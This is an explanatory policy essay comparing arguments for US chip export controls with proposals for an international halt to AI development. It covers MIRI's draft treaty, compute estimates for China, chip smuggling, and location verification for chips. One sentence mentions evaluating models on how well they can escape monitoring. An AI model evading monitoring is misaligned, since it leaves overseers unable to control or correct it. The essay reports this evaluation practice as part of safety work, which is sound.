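The last rule exists because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025 and published the weights of many of them. A treaty could not recall the published weights, but it could limit how much people improved those models.

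DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that prompted Amodei's essay on export controls, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is four times the threshold for the ban. The length of a training run is its total FLOP divided by the number of chips and the speed of each chip. The team assumes that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in practice. At that speed, a company with 1,000 H100s would need about 47 days to train R1, and someone with 16 would need eight years. If the company trained a smaller model for five days, it would use about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, which would be legal but subject to inspection. If the run continued, it would cross the ban's threshold on the twelfth day.

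Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a ceiling below the leading models of 2025 to leave a margin for better algorithms. They point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also made its members scrap ships they already had. They acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI, industry and financial markets would take losses, and the United States would give up its lead. Anyone who supports chip controls to preserve that lead would find giving it up very hard to accept.

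### Finding and watching the chips

A limit on training means little if people can train in secret, so the draft also covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025 and are about what a well-funded university laboratory has. They would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts, and two years to reach the level at which training is banned. The American rule of November 2026 on rented computing power begins at a level about 47 times higher.

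Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster above the limit, register it and move it into a declared facility. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors would monitor how the chips were used, with the help of cameras and power readings. Limits on the speed of connections between chips would also help, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was being used for, the operator would have to switch it off.

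The 120 days look optimistic even on the team's own figures. In an appendix to the draft, the team expects governments to register the largest data centres on the first day and clusters of 100 H100s by about day 100, but clusters of 16 only in the second year. It also estimates that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Anyone who gathered 100,000 of those at one secret site could reach the banned level in under three hours. Probably nobody could hide a site that large, but the figures explain why the team wants to track down old chips as well as new ones.

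Tracking chips requires checking where they are after sale. People who want a US lead in AI also favour such checks, but under the draft they would apply in the United States as well as in China.

### Restrictions on research and on states outside

Better algorithms let a developer do more with the same chips, so the draft would also restrict research. It covers methods that make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of spreading training across many small sites, and designs for faster AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban. Work on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, could continue.

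Restricting research is probably the hardest part of the proposal to accept. Scher and colleagues say they dislike it but regard it as necessary. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for governments to interview them and track where they work. They cite as precedent the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone produces it. But AI researchers can test many ideas on a modest number of chips, whereas turning nuclear secrets into a bomb requires uranium.

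The draft uses export controls to deal with countries that refuse to join. Sales of AI chips or chipmaking equipment to them would face a presumption of denial, the same standard that the United States now applies to its most restricted sales to China. MIRI argues that outsiders would then fall steadily behind because they could not replace chips that wore out. Countries that joined would get access to chips and to the coalition's data centres. If an outsider tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could move from sanctions to sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on its data centres.

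Most of the models for an international halt come from nuclear treaties. Scher and colleagues note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, yet India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it and North Korea left it. They argue that even one such failure with superintelligence could be fatal. Their draft agreement therefore sets stricter terms for leaving. A country would have to give a year's notice, surrender or disable its large clusters, and accept that others might still act against it. A nuclear power might not comply. The harshest measures are also least credible between the two founding members, where they matter most, because neither could safely bomb the other's data centres.

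### The Pause Button report

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) presents a second design, with similar conclusions. It sets out what governments would need for a "Compute Pause Button" that could stop training above a chosen size. One of its authors, Joep Meindertsma, works with PauseAI, a campaign group that wants a global pause.

They argue that a pause needs three kinds of control, and would fail if governments left out any of them. Chips could be built to limit how many operations they perform, or to stop working without a valid licence. A global registry and checks on buyers could show who has the chips. Laws could limit production and exports. Export controls are one tool among about ten, and they don't show how a buyer uses a chip after a lawful sale.

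For each tool, governments would have to write a rule, enforce it and check that people had obeyed. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this to tax, where a law sets the rate, employers withhold the money and auditors look for what they missed. Current American controls are strongest on rules. The United States enforces these rules through licences, but has much weaker ways of checking what happens to chips abroad.

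The report adds a method for keeping limits up to date. Regulators would lower the limit whenever a model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less computation than earlier models had needed. The report takes most of its tools from earlier MIRI work, so it offers less independent support for MIRI's plan. According to the report itself, some of the tools, especially the changes to chips, are not ready.

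### What halt advocates have said about today's controls

Under the draft, the United States and China would run export controls together, whereas the United States now runs them against China. Clear endorsements of today's rules from people who want a halt are hard to find.

Barnett and Scher place export controls within the US National Project, which they call extremely dangerous and do not endorse, but they say that work to stop AI technology from spreading would also help an Off Switch. One of their most important open research questions is whether the United States can keep China from getting enough compute to build dangerous models.

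The draft comes closest to endorsing export controls in an appendix on what governments could do immediately. The appendix recommends keeping advanced chip production and supply chains in "a small group of countries", studying smuggling routes, and making export controls flexible enough to keep up with new technology. It also urges governments to coordinate so that "groups of concern" cannot easily obtain chips. These recommendations assume that export controls exist and should work well. But the appendix does not name China as a target, and it recommends hotlines and shared safety standards with Beijing.

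Bourgon told Clearer Thinking how the two countries might reach a treaty. He began with regular talks between governments and a joint rule against openly releasing the most dangerous models, followed by advance notice of large training runs and better accounting for chips. His steps did not include denying chips to China.

PauseAI also concentrates on the treaty. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* quotes the group as asking primarily for an international pause that China would also have to sign. According to *reflections on pausecon 2026*, the group's main requests at its 2026 conference were a treaty between the United States and China, public statements about extinction risk, and support for a bill on evaluating AI risks.

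MIRI's team clearly endorses export controls within a treaty, and it wants governments to keep the supply chain narrow until there is one. PauseAI's main requests concern the treaty itself. One can infer support for the current American rules from these positions, but people who share MIRI's fears could reasonably reject that inference.

### Controls that bind only one side

The most obvious reason not to support today's chip export controls is that they leave American companies free to develop superintelligence. If superintelligence is about as dangerous when built in California as in Beijing, slowing Chinese developers removes the smaller part of the danger, because American developers are ahead.

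Advocates of a halt still have reasons to support the controls. Barnett and Scher argue that a pause becomes harder to coordinate as more groups become able to build frontier AI, and a shortage of chips limits that number. The controls also maintain a staff of officials who know how to license and trace chips, whom a treaty would need. Some supporters add that the controls give the United States something to bargain with, although others expect them to destroy the trust a deal requires.

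MIRI proposes to remove the imbalance through an agreement that combines a domestic halt with controls on outsiders, so American and Chinese companies would face the same limits. That is a good defence of the draft agreement, but it supports today's controls only if they make such an agreement more likely.

Under the draft treaty, members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but any sale of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could import the equipment, leave the treaty and go on producing chips for years. By this reasoning, halt advocates have a much stronger case for keeping advanced lithography machines out of China than for keeping out H200s.

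A halt also depends less on where chips are than on whether inspectors can monitor them. Someone who wants a halt should prefer a monitored chip in Shenzhen to an unmonitored one in Texas, while someone who wants a US lead would prefer the opposite. A licensed sale at least leaves a record of the buyer, unlike smuggling.

Today's controls could also weaken the chokepoint that a halt depends on. China is trying to reproduce every stage of the chip supply chain, and being cut off gives it a stronger incentive to do so, though MIRI expects progress to be slow. If China did succeed, other countries could no longer impose a halt on it by withholding chips, but a treaty could still work because Chinese and American inspectors would monitor factories in each other's countries.

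### As training needs less compute

Even a fair and universal limit on compute would weaken with time. Scher and colleagues assume that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. To give the same protection, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to shrink at the same rate, from 16 H100s to about five after one year and less than two after the second. After four years it would be a fifth of an H100, roughly one home computer. At that point governments would have to monitor ordinary people's machines, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it were possible.

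Progress may be much faster than that. In December 2025 MIRI's team published an analysis suggesting that the computation needed to match an existing model might fall 60-fold a year. At that rate the limit would fall to the level of a home computer in about a year. Individual discoveries can also bring sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

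The team's main reply is the ban on research. Both rates apply when thousands of people are free to look for better methods, and progress should slow if most of them stop. The technical body could also lower the limits as it learned of new methods, and the margin below the 2025 frontier would absorb some of the change. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the halt depend on policing ideas as well as chips. A leaked algorithm is far harder to recover than a smuggled server, and export controls on hardware do almost nothing to help police ideas.

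Cheaters could also combine many small clusters. Sixty-three sites with 16 H100s each have as much computing power as the company with 1,000 chips, so they could exceed the ban's training limit in about twelve days if they trained together efficiently. The draft counts chips as one cluster when they are networked to work together, and it restricts research on distributed training. Inspectors would still have to find the sites, and in April 2026 the team published a post on how to catch such operations.

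Delay makes all of this harder. The draft focuses on training because, in August 2025, the team thought existing models could not yet do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. Scher and colleagues warned that once models could substantially automate AI development, governments would need to control how people run them as well as how they train them. Governments would then have to inspect far more chips, and more intrusively, including chips that serve ordinary customers.

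## How far the controls have held back Chinese AI

The lead argument works only if the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by many months during the few years in which its supporters expect very powerful AI to arrive. The halt argument works only if China stays dependent on foreign chips until governments agree on a treaty, however good its models are by then. Chinese models can be close behind American ones while China still depends heavily on foreign chips. This is roughly the situation in late 2026, with Chinese developers training strong models on American chips.

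### How much computing power China has

Analysts usually count computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total speed on paper.

Anthropic cites McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written just after President Trump approved H200 sales in December 2025. *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. McGuire took the speed of each planned chip from the two companies' published roadmaps and multiplied it by an assumed number of chips. For Huawei, McGuire deliberately assumed generous numbers, two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. With half as many, which McGuire treats as the median case, Huawei would produce under 3% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

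The research group Epoch AI got nearly the same answer by estimating how many chips Huawei could finish with the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and substitutes it can obtain. It arrived at 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's 5.9 million chips are equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's share is therefore just under 4%, and it reaches only 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put the difference at roughly 25-fold. Both analyses use the chips' theoretical speed, which probably overstates Huawei's relative computing power, because its software is less mature and leaves more of each chip idle.

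*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate the computing power of Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia. A data centre has to shed as much heat as its computers draw in power, so Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on the roofs. They found four buildings with enough cooling for AI servers, three of them apparently running. To judge which chips were probably inside, they used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales and assumed that chips go into service four months after sale. They estimated that the campus has 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, or 3 to 12% across the interval. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the campus will grow to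 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

Horinger is one site, and Cottier and Bye think two others in China probably match or slightly exceed it. But the comparison still suggests that China is short of chips rather than land or electricity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put the total power capacity of data centres at over 24 gigawatts in China and 56 in the United States, little more than twice as much.

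Comparisons of whole countries are harder, because Chinese companies also use smuggled and rented chips. Anthropic writes that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions. It credits this figure to "one study" without naming it, so readers cannot check the method from Anthropic's paper. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) offers some support, because strict enforcement in its model raises the American advantage in 2027 from sixfold to twelvefold. IFP, a Washington think tank, gives a much higher figure of 21 to 49 times, but that covers only chips made in 2026 and assumes no exports or smuggling. Elevenfold is therefore a plausible estimate of the American advantage under a policy that works well, but not of the current advantage.

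ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total computing power at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, counting domestic, imported, smuggled and rented chips. A second estimate, based on how much work Chinese AI companies need their chips to do, came to 2.8 million, though its author admits it involved a lot of guessing.

Export controls and limited capital probably both contribute to China's shortage of AI chips. McGuire notes that Nvidia used to earn 20 to 25% of its revenue in China. If Chinese buyers took a fifth of Nvidia's output in 2026, they would receive about 4.6 million H100-equivalents that year, well above ChinaTalk's estimate of their current total. But they might not be able to afford that many. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the shortage partly to limited capital. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three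 years, while the four largest American cloud companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. McGuire replies that Chinese companies spend little because they cannot buy the chips. DeepSeek's researchers have repeatedly named compute as their main constraint.

### Converting a compute ratio into months

Suppose the United States has *k* times as much compute as China, and the compute behind the best models in both countries grows *g*-fold a year. China reaches today's American level after *t* years, where *g*ᵗ = *k*. Therefore

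*t* = ln *k* / ln *g*.

McGuire estimates that the largest training runs have grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If that rate is rounded to 4, an elevenfold compute advantage amounts to a lead of ln 11 / ln 4 = 1.73 years, or about 21 months. That is within the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for.

| Comparison | Ratio | Months, if compute grows fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's output and Huawei's, 2026 | 25 | 28 |
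| Colossus 2 and Horinger | 14 | 23 |
| United States and China in 2027, with strict enforcement | 12 | 22 |
| United States and China, Anthropic's figure | 11 | 21 |
| United States and China, before stricter enforcement | 6 | 16 |

These conversions are illustrations rather than forecasts, because they assume that compute alone determines how good a model is and that both countries put the same share of their compute into their best model.

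The observed gap is much smaller. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. It was then the best open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI had estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. In the technology commentary *AI*, Parekh (2026) put the American lead at three to six months in late November and expected it to grow to nine. By the same formula, a six-month gap corresponds to a compute ratio of only two.

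In January 2025, Amodei estimated that DeepSeek was 7 to 10 months behind. The estimates use methods too different to show that the gap has narrowed since then, but there is no sign that it has widened.

Comparing public models understates the American lead because American companies keep stronger models in-house. Chinese labs have also begun to keep their best models private, as Anthropic points out, which would make them look further behind than they are. Even a gap twice as large as Raschka's estimate would give developers much less time than the lead argument requires.

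### Smuggled chips, rented chips and the Nvidia affair

Much of the difference between 21 months and a few months comes from compute that Chinese companies obtained despite the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's compute. Indictments and investigative reports account for nearly 300,000, and Epoch AI assumes that many more went undetected. In one case, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers.

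Smugglers seem to have exceeded the $10 billion of trade that Amodei argued they would struggle to hide. Epoch AI's median estimate comes to about $13 billion at about $20,000 a chip, the price implied by his figures for DeepSeek. But smugglers took several years to move that much, and the $100 billion of chips that Amodei also mentioned may still be beyond them.

Renting foreign computing power has been at least as important. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report based on the South China Morning Post, estimated that China remotely accesses foreign computing power equivalent to about one million H100s in 2026, more than Huawei's output for the year. It forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast came out three weeks before Washington began requiring licences for large-scale renting, so it is better read as an estimate of how much renting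 the new rule has to stop.

Megaspeed shows how hard it can be to tell a rental business from a smuggling operation. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, describes how the company became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership passed to a new company in Singapore. Three weeks before the transfer, the Commerce Department had barred the sale of advanced chips anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China. Megaspeed had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It still won Alibaba as its main customer, raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. Suppliers needed no licence to ship the chips because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying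 it.

The case became a scandal in November 2026, when leaks revealed a relationship between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive. Rhodium Group recounts reports that the Commerce Department had paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department's export control bureau. Jensen Huang resigned but returned within two weeks. On 23 November the department added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian organisations to the Entity List.

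Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he probably became aware around 2025 that Nvidia chips might be reaching China illegally. He denied knowing at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and said Nvidia could not take responsibility for what its customers did with their chips. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

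Senators asked repeatedly how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and Huang gave no number. McGuire considers that number the most important thing the hearings could have established. Epoch AI's high estimate of smuggling is more than five times its low estimate, and shipping records from Nvidia and its customers could make the range much narrower. Congress is considering several bills against smuggling, but its members do not know whether the amount smuggled is equivalent to three Horingers or twenty.

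### Distillation and shared algorithms

Chinese developers can also save compute by training their models on the answers of American ones, which is called distillation. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers for this purpose. It doesn't estimate how many months this saves. It argues that a lab needs a certain amount of compute to distil a model well. If so, tighter chip controls would reduce distillation too.

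Shared algorithms may matter more, and the formula can include them. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability *a*-fold each year, and Chinese labs get those methods as soon as American ones do. What each side can do then grows *g* × *a*-fold a year, and the gap becomes

*t* = ln *k* / ln(*ga*).

Estimates of *a* vary widely. MIRI's draft treaty assumes threefold a year, while Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds about sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold, based on the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of ability with the least compute. With an elevenfold compute advantage and fourfold yearly growth in compute, the gap is 12 months at threefold, 9 months at sixfold and 5 months at 60-fold. So even if the controls secured the whole elevenfold advantage, fast progress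 in shared methods could shrink the lead to well under a year.

When progress is fast, a short lead can still be a large difference in ability, since the leader is as far ahead in effective compute as before. Whether a short lead is long enough depends on how it is used. Five months might be plenty of time for defenders to fix software vulnerabilities before an adversary has the same model, but developers who hope to spend six months on safety work would lose their lead before they finished.

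Chinese labs probably don't get the full benefit of every American method, because some methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a technique saves 10% of the compute in a small run but 75% in a run 100,000 times larger. A lab with fewer chips would gain less from copying such a technique, so the gap would be longer than the formula gives.

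### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published figures that suggest a weaker link between compute and capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. Outsiders had generally guessed that they took more.

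Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wants laboratories to use pretraining loss for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in frontier capability without stopping them. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers later use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for good answers, which can improve it greatly without changing the original loss. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan therefore prefers to judge finished models by several tests, including how well they can escape monitoring and how much they contribute to building their successors.

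At the speed MIRI's draft treaty assumes for an H100, 10,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under four months. Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents would need about two weeks. Huawei's chips would be less efficient in practice, so the run might take several times longer. But the controls have not kept Chinese companies from owning enough chips for one training run of this size.

Supporters of the lead argument can answer, as Anthropic did in May, that finding better algorithms takes compute too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

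software progress ∝ (research labour)⁰·⁵⁵ × (research compute)⁰·⁴⁵.

If Chinese labs had as much research talent but an eleventh of the compute, they would make progress about a third as fast, because 11⁰·⁴⁵ is 2.9. The shortage would hurt more as AI took over the research, because the labour would also need chips. If AI did all the research, progress would be about an eleventh as fast. The exponents are rough, but these estimates are a good reason to think that compute still matters when algorithms drive the gains. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also stressed that compute remains essential for research.

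This reason holds only if methods stay secret, because a lab that is slow to discover them can still copy them. The more algorithms matter, the more the lead depends on that secrecy, which export controls on chips do nothing to protect. Someone who accepts the lead argument should now care more about security inside American laboratories and somewhat less about whether the chip ratio is eight to one or twelve to one.

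The disclosure is worse for the halt argument. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) calls it really bad news for proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. One of these, Plan A, would make algorithmic progress public on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit it. If dangerous models need fewer chips, more clusters are large enough to train them, and secret projects become easier. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the disclosure covers "most" Claude models and that the strongest ones probably took more compute. Nesov guessed that a model as good as Claude Fable 5.0 would need about 10²⁶ FLOP even with the latest methods.

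The draft treaty from MIRI's team holds up better than proposals with higher limits, because it bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the figure in Anthropic's disclosure. Its weakness is that the limit would have to fall quickly. McCandlish expects progress to accelerate as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

### Whether the controls speed up China's chip industry

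Critics of the controls, including Jensen Huang, argue that cutting China off pushes it to build its own chip industry. If they are right, the controls give the US a lead now but reduce China's dependence on foreign chips, which a later halt to AI development would require.

There is some evidence for this in the market. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a forecast that domestic suppliers would take about half of China's market for high-end AI chips in 2026. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips as already running popular models and beginning to train them. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

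Epoch AI, which is otherwise pessimistic about Huawei, explains that Chinese labs could help Huawei improve its software now that they have to use its chips. Nvidia's software is good partly because leading AI companies have pushed it to its limits for years and shown Nvidia where it fails. So far the effect on Huawei has been small. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, it had to go back to Nvidia even though Huawei sent engineers to help.

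Supporters of the controls answer that Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway. Anthropic points out that China launched Made in China 2025 and its national chip investment fund years before the controls. IFP adds that the Chinese government can keep up demand for domestic chips by telling companies to buy them, so American sales would add to China's compute without displacing Huawei's sales. IFP thinks the January 2026 rule could allow China to buy about a million chips, which would give it about four times the computing power of the chips it could make itself that year.

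The H200's history since then supports them. In December 2025 McGuire thought China's refusal of an earlier Nvidia chip was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better ones. Washington then approved the H200, a much better chip, and hundreds of thousands are sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing won't let them in. Beijing is turning down chips it badly needs, so it would want self-reliance even without American controls.

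Chip controls increase demand for Huawei's products, but in 2026 Huawei can already sell more than it can produce. Supply limits its sales, and controls on equipment and memory reduce that supply. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* argues that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of processors a year if they devoted all their advanced capacity to them, but Huawei also needs memory for each one. A ban on finished chips probably does improve Huawei's software and order book over time, but for now the equipment and memory controls seem to hurt Huawei more than the ban helps it.

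Huawei also depends more on foreign parts than its present output suggests. TSMC made nearly three million processors for it in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls, and Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the ban of December 2024. About a third of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 rely on stockpiled or smuggled memory. The stockpile should run out this year. If Huawei can use only Chinese HBM, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

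By 2030 much depends on how quickly Chinese factories expand. Rhodium Group compares strict enforcement with a looser policy in which Chinese companies may rent chips through American cloud providers:

| American compute advantage in 2030 | China's chip industry expands slowly | China's chip industry expands quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 17-fold | 5-fold |
| Looser, transactional policy | 5-fold | 3-fold |

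Strict enforcement gives the United States a larger advantage whether Chinese expansion is slow or fast. But strict enforcement with fast expansion leads to the same fivefold advantage as loose enforcement with slow expansion, so if strictness itself caused the fast expansion, it would have gained the United States nothing by 2030. The effect would have to be that strong for the critics to be right on this measure, and the evidence so far suggests it is weaker. People who expect the decisive period to come before 2030 have even less reason to worry about this effect, since the benefits of strict enforcement come soonest.

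For people who want a halt, the amount of compute China has matters more than the ratio. An uncooperative China could prepare a dangerous training run with 1% of Nvidia's output if that is enough for the run. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 using only Chinese memory, and in theory that many chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in little more than a day. Other countries therefore probably can't stop China from training models at today's frontier by refusing to sell it chips, and they will be less able to each year. They could still keep it from training much larger ones. If superintelligence needs far more compute than present models, China's dependence on foreign technology may last long enough to matter. If better algorithms make superintelligence possible with a million chips, a halt will need Chinese consent and inspectors in Chinese data centres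 from the start.

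## Tracking chips after sale, which both arguments require

An export licence covers a sale, but chips can change hands afterwards. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the think tank IFP explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. This matters to people who want a democratic lead because chips that reach China shorten that lead, and to people who want a halt because inspectors cannot monitor chips that nobody can find.

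### Resale and renting

Smuggling often starts with a lawful sale. A company in a country that may buy the chips orders them and resells them, sometimes through several other companies, to someone who could not have got a licence. AI Frontiers describes a deal that Bloomberg uncovered, in which more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia over six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. To catch such a deal, officials have to trace the chips through many companies and countries, which Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes as almost impossible with the bureau's present resources.

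When a Chinese company rents chips abroad, the chips stay where they are. The company sends its code and data to a data centre in, say, Malaysia, and gets a trained model back. In November 2026 Chinese AI companies were trying to rent more Nvidia-powered capacity abroad because they feared new restrictions, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The new licence rule for large-scale renting came a week later.

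Knowing a chip's location helps officials police resale but does almost nothing to help them police renting. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* describes a chip in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Its location would be the same in both cases. To police renting, officials need to know who the customers are.

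### How a chip can prove where it is

Location verification means using technical checks to confirm that a chip is in the country where its owner says it is. The leading method measures how long a signal takes to travel to the chip and back.

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number. The landmark signs the request cryptographically, so that the chip's software can reject forgeries.
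2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Nobody can prepare the answer in advance, because the number is new each time.
3. The landmark checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied.
4. The landmark measures the time between sending the request and receiving the reply, and works out the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

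If the exchange takes *t* milliseconds and signals travel at *v* kilometres per millisecond, the chip's distance *d* from the landmark satisfies

*d* ≤ *vt* / 2.

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre and 300 km in a vacuum, which nothing can exceed.

Suppose a company has permission to install chips in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the nearest landmark is across the strait in Singapore. If a chip replies in 3 milliseconds, it can be at most 300 km away through fibre, or 450 km if the signal travelled at the vacuum speed of light. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be there, because a reply would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre, or 17 at the vacuum speed.

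A slow reply narrows down a chip's location much less. If a chip in Johor takes 30 milliseconds to reply because the network is busy, the limit on its distance from the landmark rises to 3,000 km, and the reply no longer rules out Shenzhen. Because congestion varies, the landmark can repeat the request many times and keep the fastest reply. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther from the landmark by adding delay, but can't make it seem nearer. This is why *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, judges the method hard to fake, unlike GPS.

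### Limits on accuracy, security and privacy

The method is much less precise than GPS. IAPS considers it precise enough to enforce export controls, but that depends on the location. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a chip that replies to a landmark there in 3 milliseconds could still be in southern China. Regulators would need faster replies or several landmarks whose circles overlap only inside Vietnam.

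A thief who extracted a chip's secret key could put the key in a cheap computer in Johor, which would respond to location checks on time while the chip ran in Shenzhen. Smugglers could also keep a chip offline, and the regulator couldn't tell whether it was in China, broken or in a warehouse. Regulators would need to repeat the checks regularly, because a chip that was in Malaysia in March could be in China by June.

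The most thorough public assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. It compares methods by accuracy, security, whether outsiders can verify the result, and how easily regulators can repeat the check. It favours a central system that times chips' replies, backed by physical inspections where something looks wrong. IAPS had expected a software-only version to be fairly cheap, but CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial" and warns that policymakers have given too little attention to the method's shortcomings. CSET expects the system to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but doesn't claim that it would stop smuggling.

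Timing a reply reveals which chip answered and roughly where it is, but nothing about the data or program on it. The privacy problem comes mainly from the database, which would show how many chips each owner has and where they are. Foreign buyers may also worry about what else the software could do, and CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether such measures would damage global trust in American technology. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers so that chip companies don't check their own customers, which should reassure American officials more than it reassures foreign governments.

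### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress have pressed for at least four bills on AI chips. They hope to include these bills in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

| Bill | What it would do | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require checks on where exported AI chips are | Congressional leaders have agreed to add it to the NDAA |
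| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Congressional leaders have agreed to add it to the NDAA |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment in China, and give allies 150 days to align their rules | Congressional leaders have agreed to add it to the NDAA |
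| Remote Access Security Act | Give the Commerce Department power to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad | Not one of the three bills in the agreement |

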